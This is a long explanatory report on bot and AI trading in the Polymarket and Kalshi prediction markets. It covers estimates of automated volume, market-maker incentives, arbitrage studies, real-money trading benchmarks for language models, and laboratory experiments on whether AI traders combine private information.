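The simplest automated accounts follow a fixed rule. If Yes costs 46 cents and No costs 51, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Other rule-following programs depend on speed. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a wallet that bought Polymarket's 15-minute contracts before they reflected the latest cryptocurrency prices on large exchanges. The wallet reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month. In January 2026 Polymarket introduced a taker fee in these markets to discourage such trading, according to *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026).

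Market-making programs post offers to buy and sell, and update them as conditions change. AI traders use a language model or another learned model to estimate what a contract is worth. Polystrat, for example, is an agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark, gives language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, the models can research events, store their assessments of a market and plan later trades.

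An account can belong to more than one of these groups, since a market maker may use a learned model to set its quotes. AI can also write a trading program without making the program's trading decisions. Jeff (2026), in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, an article from the investment firm IOSG, notes that building a speed-trading program used to be a serious project but now takes a weekend with coding agents. The finished program may follow a fixed rule without using a model.

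Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, which shows some of these differences but not others. Each record names the two wallets and shows which one accepted the other's offer, so researchers can separate makers from takers. They need the blockchain for this. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, tried to infer from Polymarket's live order-book feed whether a buyer or a seller had started each trade, and was right only about 59 percent of the time. Simultaneous purchases of Yes and No suggest arbitrage. Fast trading with little exposure is more ambiguous. *Polymarket Wash Trading Study* (2025) points out that it is typical of both lawful market-making programs and wash trading, in which traders fake activity by trading with themselves or with partners.

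Blockchain data don't show whether a rule, a language model or a person chose a trade, so estimating the share of wallets run by AI agents would require other evidence, such as the platform's records or a survey of owners. Some published figures lack such evidence. Jeff reports that AI-agent wallets earned returns of about 37 percent, compared with 7 to 13 percent for people, but the figure comes from Polystrat and its developer Valory, and the article doesn't explain how either group was identified. Chepkova states that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets are bots, also without explaining how they were identified.

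### Bitquery's count of Polymarket trades

The most detailed count of automated trading is in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. Bitquery wrote the article with AI tools and promotes its service in it. The count covers 1.65 billion trades, worth $34.0 billion, by 2,347,464 wallets between September 1, 2025 and August 19, 2026.

In the first of two tests, Bitquery checked every wallet against Polymarket's public directory of accounts. About 14.6 percent had no profile, which suggests that their owners had never used the website and had traded through Polymarket's programming interface. These wallets handled only 4.4 percent of the money.

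The other test was based on timing. Bitquery classed a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and its median gap between orders was under a minute. By this test, 12,685 wallets were machine-run, or 0.5 percent of the total. More than three quarters of them had a custom username and fewer than one in ten had no profile, so the lack of a profile was a poor way to find bots.

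The machine-run wallets placed 63 percent of all trades, handled 28 percent of the money and paid 37 percent of the fees. Their average trade was less than a quarter the size of everyone else's. Their share of the money is a better guide to their effect on prices than their share of trades, because splitting an order into ten adds trades without adding buying power.

Machine-run wallets handled about 16 percent of the money in September 2025 and 31 percent in August 2026. Over the same period, the share of matched money with a machine-run wallet on at least one side rose from about a quarter to 49 percent. If Bitquery's first measure counts both sides of each match, trades between two machine-run wallets made up about 13 percent of the money in August, and trades between a machine-run wallet and another wallet made up about 36 percent. The remaining 51 percent changed hands between wallets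 that had not met the test for being machine-run.

The machines' share fell steadily with the time left before a market settled:

| Time left | Matched volume | Machine-run wallets' share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55.3% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | $1.4 billion | 31.1% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | $16.2 billion | 26.1% |
| 1 day to 1 week | $3.5 billion | 19.3% |
| Over 1 week | $3.9 billion | 16.2% |

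Another $4.0 billion was in markets still open when the record ended. The first row includes both five-minute bitcoin contracts, which open and close within that time, and the final minutes of much longer markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that daily volume in Polymarket's short-term bitcoin contracts reached roughly $30 million after the five-minute version launched in February 2026. Still, only about 29 percent of the money traded by machines was traded in the last 15 minutes, compared with about 44 percent between an hour and a day before settlement.

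More than a week before settlement, machine-run wallets had a 16 percent share, so the trades they took part in made up at most about a third of the money traded. At least two thirds was traded between wallets that had not met the test.

Programs may have made some of those trades, because the test misses any program that rests or acts slowly. Bitquery's data also include an order only once someone has filled it, so they omit quotes that a market maker posts and then cancels. A program that quotes only a few quiet election markets might go hours without a trade and would rarely pass the test. The count therefore probably misses the most automation on long-dated questions.

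The overall estimate depends heavily on how automated trading is defined. If a wallet passed Bitquery's test in any one month, Bitquery counted all of that wallet's trades as automated. Counting only the months in which each wallet passed would lower the share of trades to 56.5 percent and the share of money to 23.9 percent. A wider test, based on when orders were filled instead of when wallets acted, would raise the share of money to 44.1 percent, but it may count some people as machines because a large waiting order can keep filling while its owner sleeps.

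The trade totals are more reliable than the labels. Bitquery's volume closely matches an independent series from DefiLlama, and anyone can rerun its queries. But the blockchain does not show who owns a wallet, and one firm can run many. The largest machine-run wallet handled a twentieth of the money traded by machine-run wallets, and the largest ten handled about a sixth, which suggests many owners but does not prove it.

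### Did the machines make money, and do other counts agree?

Bitquery compared the profits of machine-run wallets and other wallets in markets that opened and settled between August 11 and 19, 2026. The 3,362 machine-run wallets lost $0.47 million before fees and $2.82 million after fees. The other 84,417 wallets gained $0.77 million before fees but lost $3.86 million after fees. About 34 percent of the machine-run wallets made a profit, compared with 38 percent of the others.

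This comparison covers nine days and excludes every long-running market. It also does not mention the rebates that Polymarket pays to makers out of its fees. The rebates would probably not have changed the result. Even if the machines had received a quarter of all the fees in the sample, about $1.7 million, they would still have lost about $1.1 million.

Bloomberg's April 2026 analysis *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, examined every Polymarket wallet active since the beginning of 2025 and found that automated accounts had done much better than the others. The accounts classed as bots made $131 million in total. Most of that went to 823 wallets that each made more than $100,000, and a majority of the bots lost money. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports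 that the bots were about 5 percent of wallets and produced 75 percent of the volume.

Bloomberg used a looser definition, devised by the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova. It counts a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. A person could reach 1,000 over sixteen months by making about two trades a day. Bloomberg's analysis also covered long-running markets and many months when most Polymarket markets charged no fees. Both analyses can be right because they describe different wallets in different markets.

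Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* tracked 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical account made 46 trades, averaging $6.50 each. A rule that treated 1,000 or more trades as a sign of automation would catch 11 percent of the accounts. Those accounts traded on 39 of the 42 days, on average, but a thousand trades over 39 days is about 26 a day, which a person could place by hand. Pew did not try to identify bots.

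Pew drew its sample from recent trades in ten busy events, where frequent traders were more likely to appear, so its 11 percent figure is not an estimate for all of Polymarket. The typical very active account lost about $140 over the six weeks; 33 percent lost more than $1,000, and 27 percent gained more than $1,000. This fits Bitquery's finding that heavy trading is associated more with large gains and losses than with reliable profits.

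Fake activity and double counting complicate all of these figures. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25 percent of Polymarket's buying and selling over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the raw blockchain record shows both sides of every trade, so adding up the entries counts the same money twice.

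Pew notes that Kalshi does not release this kind of user data. Kalshi gets more of its volume from sports and less from cryptocurrency than Polymarket does, so its automated share could be quite different.

### How a market maker earns and loses money

Suppose a trading firm thinks an event has a 60 percent chance of happening. It offers to buy Yes at 58 cents and to sell it at 62. If one customer sells to the firm at 58 and another buys from it at 62, the firm keeps 4 cents and no longer has a stake in the outcome. It hopes to repeat this thousands of times.

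Now suppose news raises the chance to 75 percent, and a customer buys 1,000 contracts at 62 cents before the firm can change its quotes. The firm has received $620 for contracts worth $750 on average, an expected loss of $130. It would need 3,250 of the 4-cent pairs to recover that.

The firm protects itself by moving its quotes further from its estimate. Let *a* be the share of customers who already know about a change of *J* cents in the contract's value, and let *s* be the distance from the firm's estimate to each quote. The firm gains *s* from each ordinary customer and loses *J* − *s* to each informed one. It breaks even when:

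(1 − a) × s = a × (J − s), which gives s = a × J

If one customer in ten knows about a 15-cent change, the firm only has to quote 1.5 cents either side of its estimate. If news has just broken and six in ten know, it has to quote 9 cents either side, at 51 and 69. If every customer knows, *s* equals *J*, informed traders have nothing to gain, and the firm might as well stop quoting.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) argues that this problem is especially serious in prediction markets. People buy shares and currencies for many reasons, but hardly anyone holds an event contract except to bet on the outcome, so fewer customers trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value.

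Their data also show that makers profit from outcomes as well as from the spread. In 275 five-minute bitcoin markets on Polymarket, covering about a day of trading, persistent makers earned 91 percent of their profit when the contracts settled. They bought the side that other traders had undervalued and held it to the end, and it won 56.8 percent of the time. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found a similar pattern across 588 million Polymarket trades: successful traders supplied liquidity through waiting orders that later turned out well. A maker who holds contracts to settlement is also betting on the outcome, and has more to lose from a sudden change than one who sells each contract soon after buying it.

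Zang and colleagues cite work showing that Polymarket makers sharply reduce the number of contracts they offer as a five-minute market nears its close with the outcome still undecided. Dubach compared 313 markets and found that time to settlement had no measurable effect on depth once he accounted for each market's age, price and volume. But he observed the markets at one point in time and did not follow each one to its close, so he could easily have missed a withdrawal of liquidity in the final seconds.

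### What a withdrawal does to the published probability

For example, a market might have bids for 5,000 contracts at 59 cents and offers of 5,000 at 61. The midpoint is 60 percent, and buying 300 contracts doesn't change it. If the market makers then cancel their quotes because an announcement is due, only a few small orders from other traders might remain: a bid at 45 cents, an offer of 300 contracts at 70 and another offer at 85.

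The midpoint has now fallen to 57.5 percent, although nobody has traded or learned anything. If the same customer then buys 300 contracts for $210, the last traded price rises to 70 cents and the midpoint to 65 percent. An outsider who follows the last price might mistake the ten-point rise for news. If nobody trades at all, the last price stays at 60 cents even after the announcement has settled the question, and the outsider could miss real news.

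An outsider can spot thin liquidity by comparing the gap between the best bid and offer with the price. In Dubach's sample of 600 Polymarket markets from early 2026, the typical gap was about 2 cents when the price was near 50 cents, or about 4 percent of the price. For contracts under 10 cents, it was about 18 percent. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that patchy trading causes unusually large price movements in markets on financial events.

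An automatic market maker would keep quoting through the announcement. Polymarket began with one and later moved to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The change made liquidity less certain because supplying it on an order book is "an active, profit-seeking activity", according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), and a firm that expects to lose money can leave.

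### Who makes the markets

Kalshi has publicly confirmed that Susquehanna is one of its market makers, while Polymarket's institutional market makers are mostly unnamed, according to DeFi Rate's *Equity for Liquidity*. Kalshi also has its own trading arm, Kalshi Trading, and recruits hedge funds and quantitative trading firms, according to Davis-Diver's *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (2026).

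Jump Trading, another large firm, is set to receive small stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket in return for supplying liquidity, people familiar with the deals told Bloomberg (*Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket*, 2026). The Kalshi stake is fixed, while the Polymarket stake will grow with the trading capacity Jump provides to the company's US exchange.

Most trading firms had not joined them by June 2026, and *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* gives patchy liquidity and legal uncertainty as the reasons. Firms avoid markets with little liquidity, and their absence keeps liquidity low.

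Dubach measured how concentrated the makers are on Polymarket using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the makers' shares of trading. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized makers. For example, four makers with a quarter each have an index of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and 1 / 0.25 is four. The median market had an index of 0.031, equivalent to about 32 equal-sized makers. A tenth of the markets had the equivalent of about eight or fewer, and one to three wallets dominated some of the thinnest markets.

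These figures count wallets, so they may make the supply look more diverse than it is. If eight firms each ran four of the 32 wallets, there would be only eight independent makers. If those firms used similar models or watched the same news feed, they might all withdraw at once. Cryptocurrency markets made up 58 percent of the sample, so the median is a poor guide to markets on politics or technology. Technology questions, which draw little money, are more likely than most to depend on a few makers.

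### How the venues pay makers, and what they ask in return

Kalshi set up a program for market makers with its *Market Maker Program and Accompanying Rulebook Amendment* (2024), a filing to its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The program requires makers to quote both sides continuously in designated contracts at set hours, within a maximum spread and above a minimum size. In return, they receive benefits including payments, lower fees and different position limits, according to Kalshi's *Help Center*. Makers outside the program also pay lower fees than takers. The instructions for trading agents in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) list Kalshi's fees on a 50-cent contract as 0.44 cents for a maker and 1.75 cents for a taker.

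Kalshi's Help Center lists the products that market makers must cover, generally for 98 percent of each hour. A maker can therefore withdraw for 72 seconds an hour, long enough to avoid the release of a scheduled figure. For most of the listed team sports, the duty ends when the game starts, which is when news begins to arrive quickly. The list contains stock indexes, cryptocurrencies and sports, but no contracts on elections, interest rates or technology, the contracts outsiders are most likely to consult as forecasts. Kalshi can change the list, and some makers may have promised more in their individual agreements, which are confidential.

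Polymarket pays makers in two ways, neither of which gives them much reason to stay when news breaks. The first is a share of the fees that takers pay. Under Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, which applied until November 20, 2026, the fee was:

fee = number of contracts × rate × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the price, and the rate for political markets was 0.04. The customer who bought 1,000 contracts at 62 cents in the earlier example would have paid a fee of $9.42. Makers in political markets received a quarter of the fees as a rebate, which would have been $2.36 on that trade, compared with an expected loss of $130. Geopolitical markets charged no fee and so paid no rebate.

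Rebates now depend on volume. Under the newer rules in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*, a maker needs at least $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days to qualify for the standard rebate. This favors large makers, which are probably automated, over people who post occasional offers. (Zang and colleagues assume that makers receive no rebate at all, so they may understate what makers earned in the bitcoin markets.)

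The second payment goes to orders that wait near the midpoint, whether or not anyone accepts them. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes how the company scores each maker's orders once a minute, at a random moment:

score = number of contracts × ((v − s)/v)²

Here *v* is the maximum distance from the midpoint at which an order qualifies, and *s* is the order's actual distance. If *v* is 3 cents, each contract offered 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44, and each one offered 2 cents away scores 0.11. A maker who quotes only one side gets a third of the score, or nothing if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90. Polymarket then divides the day's reward among the makers according to their scores.

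A market that offers $100 a day in rewards pays all its makers combined about 7 cents a minute, so a firm that withdraws for ten minutes around an announcement gives up at most 69 cents. The rewards therefore help keep buying and selling prices close together on quiet days, but they do little to keep makers in the market around announcements, when outsiders most want to know the probability.

Polymarket pays more for liquidity when it expects trouble. In August 2026, it offered up to $1 million in extra rewards to support liquidity while it changed how its short-term cryptocurrency markets settle, including $550,000 for five-minute markets. *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges that same month about the design of such programs, including the risk of wash trading.

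An early episode on Kalshi suggests that losing a single important trader can harm a market. In 2021 the regulator's staff told Kalshi that it needed to amend a rule before an affiliated company could trade there, and Kalshi made the affiliate stop. Kalshi (2021) wrote in an emergency filing that the halt "harmed the market". This is weak evidence about the exchange today, because Kalshi was new and much smaller then and was arguing in the filing for letting the affiliate back in.

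A large market maker could also leave for commercial reasons. Susquehanna and the brokerage Robinhood bought control of MIAXdx, a rival to Kalshi, through a joint venture in January 2026, as DeFi Rate's *How Robinhood’s MIAX Plans Could Impact Kalshi* reports. Robinhood had sent Kalshi many of its customers, and Susquehanna was one of Kalshi's main sources of liquidity. As owners of a rival exchange, both now have a financial interest in moving business away from Kalshi.

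## Do AI traders profit, and do they make prices more accurate?

Most AI traders with published results have lost money or done worse than a simple benchmark, though a few company founders report very large profits. Profits are a poor guide to whether a trader makes prices more accurate, because a trader can earn profits or add information to the market, either without the other. Arbitrage programs help keep related prices consistent. In laboratory markets, AI traders combine their private clues well when the reasoning is simple, but badly when it takes several steps.

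### Profit without information, and information without profit

A fast trader can profit from news that everyone is about to see. Suppose a central bank announces a rate cut, and a program buys Yes contracts on the cut at 60 cents half a second before anyone else reacts. It earns 40 cents a contract, but the price would have reached a dollar a moment later without that trade.

Arbitrage means profiting from inconsistent prices. Suppose three candidates are running for one seat and their Yes contracts cost 30, 35 and 30 cents. Buying one of each costs 95 cents and brings in a dollar whoever wins, so the trader doesn't need to know anything about the candidates.

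Fees and limits on stakes can keep a well-informed trader from profiting. Kalshi's taker fee is about 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a trader who corrects a one-cent error loses money. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the leading forecasting model could not profit against the market on a 2020 exchange with capped stakes and high fees.

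A forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money by sizing bets badly. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes whose true chances are 10, 10 and 80 percent. The market prices them at 80, 10 and 10 cents, and a forecaster gives them 64, 32 and 4 percent. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score. If she splits a dollar between the outcomes according to her probabilities, as the Kelly criterion (a standard rule for sizing bets) recommends, she puts 96 cents on the two unlikely outcomes and gets back only 72 cents on average.

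Their remedy is to bet in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. For a yes-or-no contract with forecast *p*, price *q* and true chance *t*, a trader who buys 2(p − q) contracts has an expected profit, before fees and price movements, of:

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the forecast's advantage in accuracy over the price. The last term is the size of the disagreement between them, which is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore always has a positive expected profit, but a less accurate forecaster can too. For example, if the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.90, the forecast is less accurate than the price, but each contract bought at 50 cents still gains 10 cents on average.

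Whether she makes the price more accurate depends on how much she buys. Her purchases improve it at first, but if she pushes it past 0.70, it ends up further from the truth than before she bought. In a scoring-rule market, pushing the price to 0.90 would lose her money on average, because that design pays traders for improving the price. The order books on Kalshi and Polymarket don't tie a trader's profit to improving the price in this way.

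Of the rules Gu and colleagues tested on thousands of AI forecasts, only their own reliably turned accuracy into profit. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also reports that, in a small replay of past markets, changing the choice and size of bets improved trading results with the same forecaster.

### Six models with real money

*Prediction Arena* gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. From February 9 they also traded on Polymarket. All six lost money on Kalshi.

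| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Kalshi positions won at settlement | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
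| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0% | 0 |

The average Polymarket return was −1.1 percent, including the model that never traded. The difference from Kalshi is smaller than it looks because the Polymarket test lasted only four weeks. Between February 14 and March 9, the average Kalshi account lost about 12 percent. The models also traded much less on Polymarket, where they could search for markets instead of choosing from a list of 29 series. The experiment can't show whether they lost less on Polymarket because they chose better markets, made smaller bets, or faced prices that were easier to beat.

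A high win rate did not guarantee a profit. Grok 4.20 won 71 percent of its settled positions on Polymarket but lost 1.85 percent of its money, while GLM-4.7 won about 11 percent of its positions and almost broke even. A trader who buys at 90 cents has to win 90 percent of the time to break even, before fees.

Depending on the model, 71 to 97 percent of settled Kalshi positions were in weather markets. These markets are hard to beat because Kalshi's weather prices have been more accurate than the best public forecasts. A model that trades on the official forecast is using worse information than the price already reflects. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do in politics or technology markets.

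Trading costs probably account for much of the losses. The models could place only orders that filled immediately, and gaps between buying and selling prices were often 2 to 5 cents. With a 3-cent gap around 50 cents and Kalshi's taker fee, a contract costs 53.25 cents to buy and brings in 46.75 cents if sold immediately, a loss of 12 percent. The models sold between 51 and 83 percent of their positions before settlement, so they often paid trading costs both when buying and when selling.

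*PredictionMarketBench* replayed four past Kalshi events, and its results also suggest that overtrading loses money. An agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77 percent, a program that traded at random lost 0.13 percent, and a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls gained 1.67 percent. The language model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random trader about 6, but the language model lost more overall because it bought 25 times as many contracts.

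### Results from later models

Newer models have replaced all six. Prediction Arena tested four of the newer models, but only for three days with simulated money, which is too little to judge them. Gu and colleagues ran an AI agent on Kalshi with real money for a month and report an encouraging return after fees and other trading costs. They present the trial as a test of whether their betting rule is practical. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm.

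Most other recent results come from stocks and cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, and a second group that traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the second lost money.

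*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) tested newer models on a platform where agents build predictive models from disguised data and place stakes on them. Claude Opus 5.5 agents returned 20.2 percent on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2 percent. None beat the platform's own benchmark. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a stake.

A trader can profit in a rising market without skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) separates beta, the return from being invested while stocks rise, from alpha, the return from choosing well. Some of its agents beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but a simple rule that followed price trends made more than any of them.

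*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated stock account gained 34.5 percent between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 percent. The gain is not good evidence that language models can trade, because the account used fixed fallback rules in place of its models. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

The best evidence that AI helps professional investors is a study by Sheng and colleagues, cited by Galanis, in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percent a year higher than other funds. But people at those funds may still have made the investment decisions, and funds that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

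### The founders' profits

The founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander reports both claims in Astral Codex Ten and believes them, but he gives no audited accounts.

Survivorship bias is a concern because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that more than half of accounts lost money. In Bitquery's nine-day sample, machine-run wallets lost money as a group.

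But luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi claim if the figures are right. A gambler with no skill who bets at fair odds has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance (35/2,000,000) of turning $35 into $2 million, however he arranges the bets. If all of the roughly 2.3 million wallets in Bitquery's count had tried it, about 40 would have succeeded. AI forecasting companies would have made far fewer attempts, even if each tried several times. The more serious doubts are whether the account is complete and whether the money came from forecasting, speed or arbitrage.

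The claimed stock-market result is easier to explain by luck. If chance alone typically moves such a portfolio by 20 percentage points a year, about one unskilled fund in ten would beat the market by 25 points or more in a given year. Alexander concedes that the result could be luck, though the fund's record on prediction markets makes that less likely.

If the Kalshi profits are real, the trading behind them may have made some prices more accurate. Alexander suggests that AI traders succeed because they can check hundreds of small markets a week. A person might spend hours finding one mispriced contract and then be able to invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. The founder told him that the system could not repeat its gains, because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest. This account is consistent with AI traders having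 corrected the worst prices, but also with several fast programs competing for the same outdated offers.

Every dollar of trading profit comes from another trader, unless the exchange pays a subsidy. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most ordinary users end up competing against professional traders. A professional can profit by forecasting better or by waiting for customers who will accept a poor price.

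### What arbitrage does to prices

Estimates of arbitrage profits on Polymarket differ widely. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo and colleagues, 2025) estimated about $40 million in the year to April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found $291,424 in the same period and $1.12 million across all its data.

The gap arises mainly because the studies counted different trades. About $29 million of the larger figure came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the three candidates above. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases that a wallet made within 950 blocks on the blockchain, or about half an hour, and allowed a set to leave out unlikely outcomes, even though the trader could lose money if one of those outcomes occurred. Gebele and colleagues counted only complete sets bought within ten minutes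 or recorded conversions of contracts bought a few seconds earlier.

The other $10.6 million came from buying or selling Yes and No on the same question. Gebele and colleagues excluded it because Polymarket displays Yes and No as two views of a single order book. In a week of data with more than 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two views, all apparently errors in the data feed. The smaller figure is therefore a better estimate of nearly riskless arbitrage, although it leaves out profits from looser strategies.

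Price inconsistencies on Polymarket disappear faster when traders can use its conversion tool to profit from them. If exactly one of candidates A, B and C will win, a No contract on A plus a No contract on B always pays the same as one dollar plus a Yes contract on C. If the two No contracts cost 68 and 62 cents, a trader can buy both for $1.30, convert them into a dollar and a Yes contract on C, and sell that contract for 33 cents. She makes 3 cents and can use her money again immediately.

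Polymarket doesn't offer the reverse conversion, so a trader who buys all three Yes contracts for 95 cents must wait until the election to collect her dollar. In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing that traders would have needed the reverse conversion to correct, and only 36 that they could correct with the existing one. Of the 624 episodes whose length they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Inconsistent prices can therefore persist when correcting them ties up traders' money.

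Competition has reduced the profit per conversion. The median was about a dollar until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. Ten addresses earned about three quarters of the total profit.

Arbitrage of this kind makes prices consistent but not necessarily accurate. If the three candidates trade at 20, 30 and 50 cents, the prices add up to a dollar and an arbitrageur has nothing to gain, even if the candidate at 20 cents is certain to win. To correct those prices, a trader would have to find out about the candidates.

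### Can AI traders combine what each of them knows?

Galanis tested whether AI traders can learn from one another's trades. Each market had three traders and three clues, such as whether a company's sales in one country would exceed a million. Each clue was equally likely to be Yes or No. The traders' clues together always determined whether the contract would pay, but at the start no trader could work it out alone, with one exception at the medium level.

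The traders took turns trading with an automatic market maker that used a logarithmic scoring rule, for three, six or nine rounds. The first wave, in January 2026, covered 1,772 markets and eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the four levels of difficulty, and its fourth column gives the price each trader should set if all the traders reason correctly and think only about the current round.

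| Level | Contract pays if | Actual clues | Correct prices after traders 1, 2 and 3 | Median probability for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two clues are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Near 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Near 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Hardest | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

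At the easy level, trader 1 knows that the first clue is Yes. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is also Yes, so she sets the price at 0.75. Trader 2 infers from that price that the first clue is Yes, knows that the second is also Yes, and moves the price to 1.

The hardest level is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle. In a simple form, two children both have dirty faces, and each can see only the other's. A teacher announces that at least one face is dirty. The first child says she doesn't know whether hers is. The second child reasons that if his own face were clean, she would have known hers was dirty and said so. Since she didn't, his face must be dirty.

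In Galanis's market, each trader sees the other two clues but not their own:

1. Trader 1 sees two Yes clues. If the hidden one is No, exactly two are Yes and the contract pays; if it is Yes, the contract pays nothing. The right price is 0.50. If both visible clues had been No, she would have set the price at zero, so the others can rule that out.
2. Trader 2 also sees two Yes clues and leaves the price at 0.50. Had the third clue been No, he could have inferred from trader 1's price that the second was Yes. He would then have known all three clues and moved the price to 0 or 1.
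3. Trader 3 sees that he didn't. The third clue must therefore be Yes, which makes three, and the contract is worthless.

Traders have to infer the essential information from a price that did not move. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seems to have recognized it in the market. Longer markets, public comments, instructions to plan ahead, and a summary of results from earlier markets did not detectably help.

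The average trader lost £46, although correct reasoning would have earned an average of £25. In this design, the traders' combined profit depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, so a combined loss means that trading made the price less accurate. Much of the loss came from a minority of markets where the final price implied that the wrong answer was almost certain. More capable models earned more, but their profits fell when their opponents were more capable too.

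In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the medium level, every market's final price was within 10 cents of the truth, compared with 69 percent of markets in the first wave. At the hard level, 51 percent were that close, compared with 44 percent for the four most capable early teams. At the hardest level, 17 percent were, no better than the 19 percent in the first wave.

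The newer models did make fewer confident errors there. The share of markets that ended more than 90 cents from the correct value fell from 30 to 10 percent, while the share that ended near 50 cents rose from 38 to 66 percent. A price near 50 cents is safer for someone relying on it because it looks uncertain, but they still learn nothing from it.

The experiment's comparison between levels is limited because each level used the same clues every time. The right answer was always Yes at the hard level and always No at the hardest, so a team inclined to push prices up would do well at the first and badly at the second. With the weakest models, prices drifted to about 0.75 at both levels, so their apparent success at the hard level may have had nothing to do with reasoning. Stronger models have also appeared since April.

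### How well people do it

People also have trouble with this kind of reasoning. In laboratory versions of the dirty-faces puzzle, most people follow the logic in the simplest case, but far fewer do when it requires more steps. Galanis cites estimates by Kneeland that 44 percent of people can reason three levels deep and 22 percent can reason four levels deep. The early AI traders had a similar limit, and the April models did not exceed it at the hardest level.

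Page and Siemroth found that less than half of traders' private information reaches prices, so human markets, like markets of AI traders, leave out a lot. This finding can't be compared directly with Galanis's results, because Page and Siemroth used different tasks and measured the share of information in the price rather than how often the price was right.

Most traders also don't need to be well informed for a market to forecast well. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) studied real prediction markets with the same scoring rule as Galanis's and identified informed traders from their trading alone. Only this small minority earned the profits that theory predicts for informed traders, and markets that included them made better forecasts. Adding thousands of AI traders should therefore improve accuracy only if some of them know something the existing traders don't or reason better than they do.

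### Who pays for the research?

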